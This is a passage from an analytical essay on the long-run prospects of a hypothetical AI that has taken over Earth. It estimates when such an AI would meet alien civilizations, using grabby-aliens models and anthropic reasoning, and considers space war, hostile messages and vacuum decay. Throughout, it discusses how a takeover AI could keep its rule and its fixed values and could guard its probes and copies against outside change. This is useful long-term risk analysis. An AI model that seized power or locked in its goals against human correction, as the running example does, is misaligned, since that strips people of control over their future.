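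One explanation is that small, long-lived stars don't support advanced life. Such stars flare, and a planet close enough to be warm may always keep the same side facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this solves the puzzle only if small stars produce almost no advanced life in any environment. Life on ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems.

They prefer to explain why humans appeared so early by proposing a deadline. In their model, a *grabby civilization* is an expanding civilization that visibly changes the space it occupies, prevents new civilizations from arising there, and lasts until another displaces it. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no empty regions will be left for later civilizations to arise in. Humans would then be early compared with all the civilizations that could have evolved in a universe that stayed empty, but roughly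 typical of those that evolve before the deadline.

The deadline applies to any kind of life, however it evolves. People still disagree about whether our early date is evidence for the deadline, because the answer depends on how to reason from one's own existence.

### Fitting the model to what we know

In their simulations, Hanson and colleagues scatter up to 100 million possible starting points at random through a box of space, with starting times that follow the *t*ⁿ rule. They go through these from earliest to latest and delete any that lie inside territory an earlier civilization has already reached. Each remaining civilization expands in every direction at the same constant speed until it meets a neighbour. Later events at the border don't affect the meeting times.

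The model has three parameters: the power *n*, the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, and the speed at which they expand. The value of *n* comes from the hard steps, with some adjustment because the model applies the rule to whole regions of space instead of single planets.

Hanson and colleagues estimate how often grabby civilizations appear by assuming that our date is a typical one for such a civilization to start. If these civilizations appeared much more often than the model's best fit, they would have filled space long ago, and our date would be implausibly late. If they appeared much less often, most would start long after today, and our date would be implausibly early. Treating our date as equally likely to have any rank among the start dates, from earliest to latest, fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.

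This does not require humans ever to become grabby. Hanson and colleagues compare our position to standing on a strange planet and judging how high you could jump. You could learn about the planet's gravity from that height even if you never jumped.

The empty sky is evidence that expanding civilizations travel fast. Olson had already made this inference in models that began in 2015. Earth can see a rival 1.5 billion light years away only if it started at least 1.5 billion years ago, because its light takes that long to get here. At half the speed of light, the rival itself would take 3 billion years to arrive, so it would be visible but not yet here if it started between 1.5 and 3 billion years ago. At nine tenths of the speed of light, that range of starting dates shrinks from 1.5 billion years to about 170 million. Fast civilizations are therefore usually either not yet visible or already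 here, and if one were already here, humans would probably never have evolved.

Slowly expanding civilizations would be conspicuous. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculates that the nearest visible one would typically cover about 1% of the sky (roughly 2,000 times the area of the full Moon), give or take a factor of ten. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit very badly with the fact that we see no such civilizations, and conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. This inference fails if their territory looks almost normal, and Ivliev criticizes the model for assuming that it would look different. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders between occupied and empty regions.

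The AI in the running example expands at half the speed of light. When Hanson and colleagues simulate grabby civilizations expanding at that speed, with *n* = 6, at least three quarters of them can see another one at the moment they start. If such neighbours existed, the chance of a sky as empty as ours would have been at most one in four. Our empty sky therefore counts against this version of the model, though less than it would count against one with slower expansion.

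### How long the AI would have

From all three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40% to 50% of space. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, in a region with a radius of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 billion light years. A civilization that starts expanding now would meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. By these estimates, the AI would get at most about 1% of the 2.5 billion galaxies it could have settled if nobody else were expanding.

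They also give detailed results for two versions of the model:

| Share of civilizations that have met another | *n* = 6, half the speed of light | *n* = 12, three quarters of the speed of light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.019 billion years | 0.006 billion years |
| 25% | 0.488 billion years | 0.188 billion years |
| 75% | 2.226 billion years | 0.882 billion years |

Meetings come sooner with *n* = 12 mainly because a higher power makes civilizations start closer together in time. The difference in speed has little effect. If all civilizations expand twice as fast, they have to start twice as far apart for space to fill up by the same date, so the time to a meeting hardly changes.

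In both versions, the chance that the first meeting falls in any given year stays nearly constant, at about 1 in 1.7 billion with *n* = 6 and 1 in 650 million with *n* = 12. That makes it easy to fill in the dates between the published figures. The chance that the AI has met nobody is roughly:

| Time since launch | *n* = 6 | *n* = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million years | 99.5% | 98% |
| 100 million years | 95% | 86% |
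| 1 billion years | 55% | 21% |

Even if the universe is full of grabby civilizations, the AI would probably rule undisturbed for 100 million years. That is long compared with human history, but in that time the AI's frontier would get only 50 million light years from Earth.

These chances may be too low, because the published figures include civilizations that can already see a neighbour when they start. We can't see one, so our nearest neighbour is probably further away or younger than average. But the simulations also simplify the expansion of space, which raises the chances. When Hanson and colleagues tested a closer fit to the real expansion, it had a similar effect to a higher *n*, which makes meetings happen sooner.

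Much more importantly, every figure in both tables assumes that grabby civilizations exist. If the probability that they exist is *g*, and the table gives a chance *S* of meeting nobody by some date, the overall chance of meeting nobody by then is 1 − *g*(1 − *S*). The previous section's rough odds gave about a 24% chance that any other civilization exists in the observable universe. Setting *g* to 24% is generous, because it assumes that if there are any others, some are grabby. Even so, it raises the chance that the AI is undisturbed after a billion years from 55% to 89% with *n* = 6, and from 21% to 81% with *n* = 12. Hanson and colleagues would choose a higher *g*, since they take our early appearance in the universe's history as evidence that grabby civilizations exist.

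### What changes if there are no hard steps

Mills and colleagues challenge the first stage of this argument. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason for it to have taken so long on Earth. They answer that humans could not have existed in the environment Earth had for most of its history. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the planet's history. Open fires need more, about 88% of today's level.

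On this view, evolution may have taken each step fairly soon after the environment allowed it. The delay came from slow changes in the planet's chemistry and geology, and no biological step had to be improbable.

The case for hard steps also relies on events that seem to have happened only once in 4 billion years. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Happening only once suggests that these steps were difficult, but the first lineage to make a breakthrough may have taken over the available niche and kept others from repeating it. Other lineages may also have made the same breakthrough and died out without leaving a trace.

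Mills and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora*. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired the structures they use for photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* did something very similar with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three living species with these newer structures. If such species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that it had happened twice.

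This is a serious alternative, but Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted hard steps. They acknowledge that the five candidates are fairly evenly spaced, as the hard-steps model predicts, at an average of 840 million years apart. They also allow that the rise of oxygen might have been luck, in which case there would still be hard steps, but geological ones. Better telescopes could help to decide, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old planets like Earth.

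If Mills and colleagues are right, civilizations should tend to arise a few billion years after suitable planets form. Most of the universe's planets may have already formed, so humans would then not look especially early. That would remove the main reason to believe in a deadline, and with it the main reason to think that others already hold nearly half of space.

It would not show that the AI has no neighbours. Olson's models never needed the *t*ⁿ rule. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, assumes that expanding civilizations appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. The fraction of space they have not yet reached at time *t* is

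*g*(*t*) = e^(−*X*(*t*))

where *X* is the average number of civilizations whose frontiers would have reached a given place by then. (This *g* is a fraction of space, not the probability in the earlier formula.) Olson then sets the overall rate by assuming how late humanity has arrived, either at the average date for comparable civilizations or one or two standard deviations after it. Across 81 scenarios, with speeds from a tenth to nine tenths of the speed of light, the nearest visible civilization is nearly always at least a quarter of a billion light years away. In every scenario at nine tenths of the speed of light, an observer like us should expect to see fewer than one.

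The two approaches treat the timing of humanity's appearance differently. If no civilizations expand, Olson's model puts humanity only slightly earlier than average, so no deadline is needed to explain our timing. Olson assumes that some civilizations expand and asks how common they could be. Hanson and colleagues also argue that expanding civilizations probably exist.

Kipping goes further and removes almost everything except a constant rate, a speed and an earliest starting date, partly because objections to hard steps have weakened the grabby-aliens model. If the earliest civilizations could have set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, civilizations expanding at a tenth of the speed of light would hold half of space today if about 1 in a million galaxies had ever produced one. The required fraction is inversely proportional to the cube of the speed, so at half the speed of light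 about 1 in 125 million galaxies would be enough.

If we extend Kipping's formula a little way into the future, it also gives a rough forecast for the AI. If expanding civilizations hold half of space today and travel at the AI's speed, the AI has about a 60% chance of meeting none of them in its first billion years. If they hold a tenth of space, the chance is about 93%. The first figure is close to the 55% that the grabby-aliens model gives with *n* = 6, even though this calculation uses no hard steps. Hard steps therefore matter less for the meeting date than for the claim that so much of space is already occupied. Without them, we need another way to estimate the occupied fraction, and so far no observation provides one.

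If most galaxies have produced at least one technological civilization, all but a tiny fraction of those civilizations must have failed to expand, chosen not to, or been stopped, because one expander per 125 million galaxies would have filled half of space by now. Whatever held them back might also hold back the AI, in which case its rule could be safe from distant rivals but never spread far from Earth.

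### Neighbours with different speeds

All these models give every expanding civilization the same speed. Olson argues that such civilizations would probably reach similar practical limits of technology. Hanson and colleagues add that competition rewards faster travel and that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. These are reasonable arguments that civilizations that have competed for a long time would expand at roughly similar speeds, but they don't show that a new one would match the others from its first launch. Hanson and colleagues also accept that real speeds might vary with local resources and obstacles.

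Differences in speed would greatly affect how much space the AI controls. If the rival in the original example travelled at nine tenths of the speed of light while the AI stayed at half, they would meet after about 430 million years instead of a billion. The AI's territory would then have a radius of 0.21 billion light years and the rival's 1.29 billion, so the rival would hold 216 times as much space.

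The AI also gets less warning. Its leading probes still first see the rival after about 330 million years, but they now have only about 100 million years to prepare. The rival isn't visible from Earth until 500 million years after launch, when the two sides have already met. If nothing slowed the rival down, it would reach Earth about 170 million years later.

If civilizations expand at different speeds, the fastest would end up with most of the territory even if they were a minority. In the same time, one that travels at nine tenths of the speed of light covers almost six times the volume of one that travels at half. Slow civilizations would also be visible for longer before they arrived, so the fact that we see none is stronger evidence against slow ones than against fast ones. If the AI has neighbours, they probably expand faster than it does.

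The AI could travel faster than half the speed of light by using Armstrong and Sandberg's more powerful engine designs. These need more energy, which the swarm around the Sun could easily supply. An AI that expected fast neighbours would have a strong reason to use these engines, because a rival would have to fight or bargain for any galaxy the AI reached first.

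## Choosing how to reason from our own existence

Sandberg and colleagues estimate that we are probably alone in the observable universe, while Hanson and colleagues think that grabby civilizations already hold nearly half of space. Both groups are explaining the same observation, that we see no sign of aliens. Much of their disagreement is philosophical and concerns what we can learn from the fact that we exist at this date and on this kind of planet.

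### Two rules and a toy case

Most answers use one of two rules, which Bostrom set out in a 2002 book. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers like us. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen group, the *reference class*, which favours worlds where observers like us make up a large share of that group.

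Suppose only two worlds are possible, Sparse and Busy, and they start out equally likely. They are the same size, and every civilization in them has the same number of people. Some civilizations have our evidence, meaning they arise at about our date and see an empty sky.

| | Sparse | Busy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilizations that ever arise | 10 | 1,000 |
| Civilizations with our evidence | 5 | 100 |
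| Share with our evidence | 50% | 10% |
| Probability under SIA | 5% | 95% |
| Probability under SSA | 83% | 17% |

Under SIA, we compare the number with our evidence in each world, 100 in Busy and 5 in Sparse, and conclude that we live in Busy. If we use SSA instead, we compare the shares, 10% and 50%, and conclude that we live in Sparse. Observation can't settle which rule to use, because both rules assume the same facts about the two worlds.

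The odds under SSA also depend on the reference class. If the class contains only civilizations with exactly our evidence, every member has that evidence in both worlds, so the odds stay even.

Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. If two theories of physics fit the data equally well but one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA makes that theory a trillion times more likely than the other before anyone runs an experiment. Bostrom calls someone who reasons this way a "presumptuous philosopher". There is no agreed way to choose the class of observers that SSA uses. If the class includes everyone who will ever live, SSA makes a long and populous future look unlikely, because nearly everyone in such a future would live later than we do.

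A third approach, Stuart Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* (ADT), is about what to do rather than what probabilities to assign. It leaves the odds in the toy case even, but counts the effects of everyone who reasons the same way and so makes the same choice. Suppose that preparing for neighbours lowers a civilization's welfare by 1 unit, but prevents a loss of 2 units in Busy and no loss in Sparse. If all civilizations with our evidence prepare, they gain a total of 100 units in Busy or lose 5 in Sparse. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, should therefore prepare, just as if SIA were true. An average utilitarian divides the gain among 1,000 civilizations in Busy and the loss among 10 in Sparse, which gives a gain of 0.1 against a loss of 0.5. They therefore shouldn't prepare, which matches SSA.

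### Why SIA predicts a crowded universe

SIA favours worlds where civilizations are common, but not so common that an expanding one would have taken Earth before humans evolved. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) calculates the balance between these two effects.

The calculation starts from ranges much like those that led Sandberg and colleagues to conclude that we may well be alone, but with an even more pessimistic typical value for the origin of life. In the simulation, civilizations expand at 80% of the speed of light. On average, probes from Earth would find about 95% of the space they could reach already settled. Other civilizations would eventually have settled about two thirds of the remaining 5% if nobody had come from Earth.

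Finnveden prefers ADT to SIA and treats these figures as a guide to action for total utilitarians. A commenter on the post points out that ADT and SIA don't match perfectly. They differ, for example, in how they weigh a theory in which Earth is certain to have life and no other planet does against one in which every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA gives the first theory twice the weight, because it guarantees that we exist. A total utilitarian using ADT also counts similar reasoners on other planets, and so gives far more weight to the second theory.

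SIA also affects how fast we should expect anyone to travel. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, let γ be the rate at which civilizations at our stage appear, *q* the fraction of them that go on to expand, and *v* their speed. (This *q* is not the earlier chance that a meeting ends the AI's rule.) The number of civilizations with our evidence is proportional to

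γ × e^(−γ*qv*³*s*)

where *s* is a constant that reflects how much time and space earlier civilizations have had. The exponential is the fraction of space that nobody has taken yet. If every order of magnitude of γ is equally likely, averaging over γ leaves a weight of 1/(*qv*³). SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*, and that of each speed by *v*³. Worlds where few civilizations expand, or where they expand slowly, leave more room for civilizations like ours to arise.

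SIA drastically shifts beliefs about speed toward lower values. Someone who thought practical limits of a tenth and nine tenths of the speed of light were equally likely would become 99.9% sure of the lower one. If the choice were between a tenth and a half, the odds would be 125 to 1 for a tenth, so SIA makes the speed in the running example look optimistic.

Finding no alien civilizations in the sky is evidence against slow expansion, because slow civilizations are visible for a long time before they arrive. If a survey would have noticed a fraction *F* of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us, and it found none, the weight on each speed *v* becomes 1/(*v*³ + *F*(1 − *v*³)). In the choice between speed limits of a tenth and nine tenths of the speed of light, the probability of the slow limit falls from 99.9% with no survey to 88% if *F* is a tenth and 63% if *F* is a half.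 A perfect survey would bring it back to 50%. Olson and Ord do not estimate *F* for existing telescopes, but it is unlikely to be close to one because most surveys so far have covered only nearby galaxies.

No survey changes the shift in *q*. Olson and Ord read the shift as a warning that something tends to stop civilizations after they reach our stage, possibly by destroying them. An AI that replaced its makers and then expanded would count as an expanding civilization, so the warning applies to AI takeover only if the AI doesn't expand. Once the AI in the running example has begun to settle other galaxies, the shift disappears, because a low *q* made that unlikely.

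Olson and Ord offer the low speeds as a test of SIA. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, that counts against both SIA and its pessimistic conclusion about survival.

### Running one model under every rule

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), by Tristan Cook, applies all three approaches to a single model. The model has eight uncertain parameters, each with a range of values that Cook considered plausible before looking at the evidence:

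| Parameter | Starting range |
| --- | --- |
| Number of hard steps | At most 20, in three versions with medians of 0, 1 and 3 |
| Average time for each hard step | 1 billion to 10²⁰ billion years |
| Total time for easier steps | 0.1 to 4.5 billion years |
| Chance of passing one-off tests, such as having a suitable planet | Up to 100%, with low values less likely |
| Longest time that any planet stays habitable | 5 billion to 20,000 billion years, with a median of about 10 billion |
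| Habitability of the early universe, compared with today | One ten-billionth to 99% |
| Fraction of civilizations that become grabby | 1% to 100% |
| Speed of expansion | 1% to 100% of the speed of light, with a median of half |

Cook calls the three versions bullish, balanced and bearish. The bullish version has the fewest hard steps and so the most civilizations. In the balanced version, the median is about one civilization at our level or above in a volume the size of the observable universe.

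The evidence is that we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old that has about a billion habitable years left, and that we see no grabby civilizations. Cook also tries a more cautious version of that last observation, which is only that we aren't inside a grabby civilization's territory. With the stronger observation, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is:

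| Rule | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only people in civilizations that are not grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting everyone | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The ADT rows show how much weight to give the possibility that we are alone when making decisions, not how probable it is. A total utilitarian should act as if each volume the size of the affectable universe contained about 40 grabby civilizations.

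The choice of rule therefore matters far more than whether we make optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about life. The rules still give different answers even if grabby civilizations simulate so many civilizations like ours that most observers with our evidence live in simulations.

The SSA result depends on whether planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, our date and our star are fairly typical, and under SSA they can be explained without aliens. If they can, our date is unusually early, and a deadline set by grabby civilizations becomes a more plausible explanation. According to Cook's summary, anyone certain that such planets are habitable should conclude that grabby civilizations are probably within the affectable universe.

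The figures in the appendix show a smaller change. When Cook uses broad, even ranges for the parameters and requires the longest-lived planets to stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the probability of being alone is still 59%. It falls to 40% only when the calculation uses the more cautious observation that we aren't inside anyone's territory. So if planets around small stars are habitable, SSA would give roughly even odds that we're alone instead of a confident answer.

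### Two worlds the AI might be in

Cook describes two example worlds in detail. One has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and the other has about 150. In both, the planets of long-lived stars are uninhabitable.

| | 7,000 civilizations | 150 civilizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard steps | 5, averaging 75 billion years | 8, averaging 23 billion years |
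| Civilizations that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Speed of expansion | 80% of the speed of light | 85% of the speed of light |
| Earth's share of the affectable universe | about 0.1% | 31% |
| Median wait until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

By Ord's count, Earth's civilization would get about 20 million galaxies in the crowded world and about 6 billion in the roomy one. The AI in the running example would get fewer in either world because it is slower than its neighbours.

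Of the million combinations that Cook drew at random, the world with 7,000 civilizations fits our evidence best under both SIA and SSA. Under SSA, we are still probably alone, because Cook's starting ranges contain a great many worlds with nobody else in them. Each of those fits somewhat less well, but together they outweigh the crowded ones.

A total utilitarian using ADT has the most at stake in the world with 150 civilizations. That world has enough civilizations like ours to make the same choice many times, but few enough that each controls an enormous territory.

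### Hanson's reply

Cook's SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who had implicitly used SSA with the same reference class and concluded that grabby civilizations exist. Cook suspects that they switched reference classes partway through. They compared Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long when they estimated the number of hard steps, but compared humans with all civilizations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years, to show that humans are early.

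According to Cook, using one class throughout removes most of the puzzle. If the class is planets like Earth, humans are not especially early, because stars will mostly stop forming and nearly all the life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years. If the class is all planets, our living on a short-lived one is evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are uninhabitable. Either would make our date less surprising.

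In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson answers that the original paper already allowed for both of these explanations. The deadline is a third explanation, which Cook's analysis doesn't rule out. Hanson adds that Cook's starting ranges favour few hard steps and short-lived planets, even though the median planet lasts about 5,000 billion years. Because Cook's model gives so little weight to many hard steps on long-lived planets, it can't show that this combination doesn't occur.

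Hanson is right that Cook has not refuted the deadline. But the complaint about hard steps applies less to another of Cook's tests, which treats every number of hard steps from 1 to 30 as equally likely and gives similar results. The remaining dispute is mostly about small stars, because if their planets are unsuitable for advanced life, there is little left for the deadline to explain.

### Rivals that could be much closer

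All these models place civilizations at random in space, which puts the nearest ones in distant galaxies. But life might spread between stars on drifting rock or dust (*interstellar panspermia*). If life began only once in our galaxy but reached billions of planets, other civilizations might have arisen tens of thousands of light years away instead of hundreds of millions.

*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that our own existence favours panspermia, because universes with panspermia might contain a billion times as many civilizations. The argument relies on SIA, so anyone who rejects SIA can reject it too. Accepting the argument also makes it harder to explain why we see no alien civilizations.

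Even a nearby civilization would probably meet the AI only if the two began expanding at about the same time. At half the speed of light, a civilization could cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years. A rival in the Milky Way that started earlier than that would normally have reached us already, and one that starts much later than the AI would find the galaxy already occupied. If starting dates are scattered over a billion years, the chance that any particular civilization started within the past 200,000 years is about 1 in 5,000. At a tenth of the speed of light, which SIA favours before astronomical observations are taken into account, the chance of a recent enough start is still only about 1 in 1,000. But if such a rival exists, the AI could meet it within 100,000 years.

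SIA also favours the silent ruler considered earlier, which would leave young planets free to produce civilizations like ours. Suppose we initially gave such a ruler a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing, but its existence would allow a million times as many civilizations like ours. SIA would then make it about 99% likely. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust SIA. Someone who trusts it should worry more about the AI's launch than about any meeting a billion years from now.

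### Are other civilizations really billions of years away?

In their report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect billions of years to pass before Earth's descendants see another civilization. That fits both Cook's roomy world, where the median wait is 20 billion years, and SSA, under which the wait is probably endless. The crowded world's median of 1.5 billion years is roughly consistent with their estimate, but it leaves a 50% chance of a shorter wait.

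Assuming that no grabby civilization is visible yet in that world, Cook estimates a chance of about 1 in 20 million that light from one will reach Earth within the next hundred years. At a constant rate, the chance over the next 100 million years would be about 5%. The grabby-aliens model with six hard steps gives the same chance of a meeting in that time.

In this case, the date when a rival civilization becomes visible from Earth is close to the date when it meets the AI. If the rival expands at 80% of the speed of light and becomes visible in 1.5 billion years, then by the earlier formula it would meet the AI roughly one to two billion years from now, ignoring the expansion of space.

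Hanson and colleagues' estimate of 200 million to 2 billion years until a meeting fits the lock-in report's "billions of years" less well. That figure is therefore a reasonable guess for the typical case but too confident as a minimum. Cook makes the safer claim that the first sighting will probably take at least hundreds of millions of years.

### Judging without a settled rule

Philosophers have not agreed on a rule, so anyone who wants a forecast has to divide their confidence between SIA and SSA. In Cook's balanced version, the probability that somebody else is out there is nearly 100% under SIA and about 15% under SSA. Equal confidence in the two rules gives about 57%, while 20% confidence in SIA gives about 32%. Forecasters should disclose that most of their number reflects how much they trust SIA.

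If the probability that grabby civilizations exist is 57% instead of the earlier 24%, the AI's chance of meeting nobody in its first billion years is lower. Using the calculation from the previous section, it falls from 89% to 74% if there are six hard steps, and from 81% to 55% if there are twelve. Even at 55%, the AI is more likely than not to be undisturbed for a billion years.

Someone deciding what to prepare for needs to consider how much their actions could matter, as well as what is likely. Brian Tomasik's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* judges each explanation of why we see no aliens by how plausible it is, how our own existence affects its probability, and how much good people could do if it were true. The most plausible anthropic views count against the explanation that life or intelligence hardly ever arises, but Tomasik thinks it may still deserve a lot of weight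 because our actions would matter so much if it were true.

Cook prefers ADT and thinks the results matter most for how people design advanced AI, whose values and commitments may become fixed long before it meets another civilization. But the weights also depend on what would happen when civilizations meet. In Cook's simple models, a high chance of war makes a total utilitarian give more weight to an empty universe, and good prospects for trade make an average utilitarian give more weight to a crowded one. The weights guide decisions rather than predict how many civilizations exist, so someone with good reason to act as if there were 40 rivals may still think there are probably none.

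The choice between SIA and SSA matters least for the near future. Even under SIA, Cook finds a negligible chance that a grabby civilization will reach Earth or become visible from it in the next thousand years, unless its light is already arriving and astronomers have missed it. Over longer periods, it might be most useful to learn whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. Someone who uses SIA already expects neighbours and would hardly change their mind, but someone who uses SSA could go from fairly sure that the AI is alone to quite unsure.

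## Judging whether occupied space can be taken by force

If the AI meets another power, that power can end the AI's rule only if it can take or destroy what the AI holds. Otherwise, each side keeps whatever it reached first, and the AI's values remain locked in across its territory.

The *offence-defence balance* is the ratio of the resources an attacker needs to take or destroy something to the resources the defender needs to keep it. Suppose an attacker needs ten times as much as the defender. In the earlier examples, the rival held 8 times as much space as the AI if both expanded at half the speed of light, and 216 times as much if the rival was faster. The first rival would lose a war and the second would win, if each could use all its resources in the fight. Destroying something usually takes fewer resources than capturing it, so the AI could still be destroyed even if it couldn't be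 conquered.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would follow if star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make such an advantage extreme and permanent. Groups could still trade star systems or give them away, but whoever claimed the most at the start could keep it indefinitely. If the premise about defence is right, this would favour an AI that expands early.

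### Why defenders may have the advantage

In a 2026 talk, the podcaster Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each galaxy has its own ruling power, which uses the energy of all the galaxy's stars and has nothing useful left to invent. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, roughly the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda.

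Invaders have to carry everything across that gap, including the fuel to stop. Braking takes thousands of years, and the exhaust points toward the defender, who will almost certainly see it. The invaders then face an opponent with the material and energy of a whole galaxy, while their own reinforcements are millions of years away.

An attacker who only wants to destroy things doesn't need to brake. But the defender only has to push an incoming object slightly off course, which will usually make it miss everything because space is so empty. Thin clouds of dust would also help, because a fast object hits each grain with enormous force.

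Distance also makes targets hard to find. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and any beam of light it fires takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. With good telescopes, the attacker could predict where a star will be by then, but not where a machine that changes course at random will be. A defender that scattered its machines and backup copies away from stars and planets would probably survive even a surprise attack.

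*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned online review of Millidge's argument, thinks the conclusion is probably right but disputes several of the steps. Scattered machines give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, so scattering them doesn't hide the civilization. Pushing a heavy projectile aside also takes far more energy than the word "nudge" suggests. On the other hand, beams spread out over such distances more than Millidge allows, which makes attacking harder. (The review's own figures for this don't agree with each other, but the correction is in the right direction.)

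The review's most important objection is that Millidge assumes two equal powers. This leaves out the cases where an attacker is most likely to win, and the AI's rival might well be older and larger. But even a much larger rival might not have much advantage at the border, because each side would hold about half the galaxies within 10 million light years of any point on the border. In the example where the rival holds eight times as much space, help from its home would have to cross a billion light years. The rival's total size would therefore matter only in an extremely long war.

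The AI's newest settlements would be much weaker than its older ones. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, each settlement starts as a single 30-gram machine. Suppose it takes a million years to fill its galaxy and build defences. The frontier moves half a million light years in that time, so when the two powers meet, only about 0.3% of the AI's territory is still unprepared. War might change who holds those galaxies without affecting the rest.

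### What favours an attacker

A kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries about 3.3 megatons of energy, as much as a large hydrogen bomb. Any craft that can travel between galaxies is therefore a weapon if it doesn't slow down.

Very fast objects also arrive soon after the light that would reveal them. An object launched from 100 light years away at 99% of the speed of light arrives about a year after the light of its launch. At the same speed, an object launched from 2.5 million light years away arrives about 25,000 years after that light, but the defender gets this much warning only by noticing the launch. A small, cold object might escape notice until it was close. An attack with a beam of light gives no warning, because the beam arrives as soon as any light that could reveal it.

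These weapons work best against targets that can't get out of the way. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours whoever attacks first. The paper is about states on Earth, whose satellites follow predictable orbits close to their enemies. Arguments about war between galaxies don't apply there, because the defender has neither distance from the attacker nor time to respond.

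An AI that had just taken over Earth would be similarly vulnerable to a nearby alien power, because an attacker could calculate Earth's position long in advance. Once the AI had copies in many star systems, no single strike could destroy it. Earth would still be an easy target, though, so an attack could end the AI's rule over humans even if the AI survived.

### Messages as weapons

A rival could also attack with information. A radio message takes few resources to send and travels at the speed of light, so it could reach the AI long before any ship. It might contain a program that takes over the computer running it, plans for a useful machine with a hidden purpose, or an argument that changes the AI's goals.

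None of these works unless the AI does something with the message. It could study messages on an isolated computer or ignore them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any input that might change their values. But an AI that ignored all messages would miss warnings and offers of peace.

Having many copies protects the AI against random errors, but less so against messages that corrupt it. If the copies think alike, a message that corrupts one could corrupt them all, and a majority vote among them would not correct the problem.

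The sender's main problem is that it would be writing for a mind it had never met. The AI's own expansion could solve this problem, because every probe carries a copy of the AI. A rival that captured a probe could test messages on the copy until one worked. An AI that expected neighbours would have good reason to make its probes erase themselves on capture, and to make its copies differ in ways that don't affect their goals.

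### Vacuum decay

Some acts would destroy the space that both sides wanted. The most extreme candidate is *vacuum decay*. The fields that fill empty space may be in a *false vacuum*, a state that is stable against small disturbances even though a lower-energy state exists. A tiny bubble of the lower-energy state would collapse, because forming its surface takes more energy than its interior releases. But a bubble above a certain size would grow at nearly the speed of light, change the laws of physics inside it, and destroy everything it reached.

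*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 physicists' estimates of whether artificial vacuum decay is possible. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is false, and an 18.8% chance that, if it is, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay.

The answers behind that second average were deeply split, with eleven of the 20 physicists answering 0% and five answering between 90% and 100%. Some of those who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the hot early universe or some later natural event would already have done so. Those who gave the high answers thought that a determined civilization could eventually do anything the laws of physics permit. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9%, but only 20 of the 105 physicists contacted replied, and some who refused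 were worried about how the media would report the results.

The online essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a galactic civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25%, and the chance that our vacuum is false at around 90%. More than half of the 25% comes from unknown physics of gravity at very high energies. The essay argues that natural particle collisions show that ordinary accelerators are safe, but don't rule out deliberate triggering, because nothing in nature resembles the carefully arranged collisions that an advanced civilization might attempt. Both estimates are informed guesses about physics that nobody can yet test.

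Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest. It might appeal to a power that preferred an empty universe to one run by the AI, or that wanted a threat nobody could ignore. It could also happen by accident.

Vacuum decay is also the first case so far in which a power the AI never meets could end its rule. A bubble that starts today could reach Earth from anywhere in the affectable universe, and the AI would get almost no warning. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread at the speed of light, some of whom trigger the decay. A bubble that starts behind the frontier never catches up with it, so some of the galaxies settled last survive. With an average of 100 triggers, about 11% of galaxies would escape. An AI expanding at half the speed of light would not have this protection. A bubble that started at the border a billion years from now would eventually cover everything the AI could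 ever settle.

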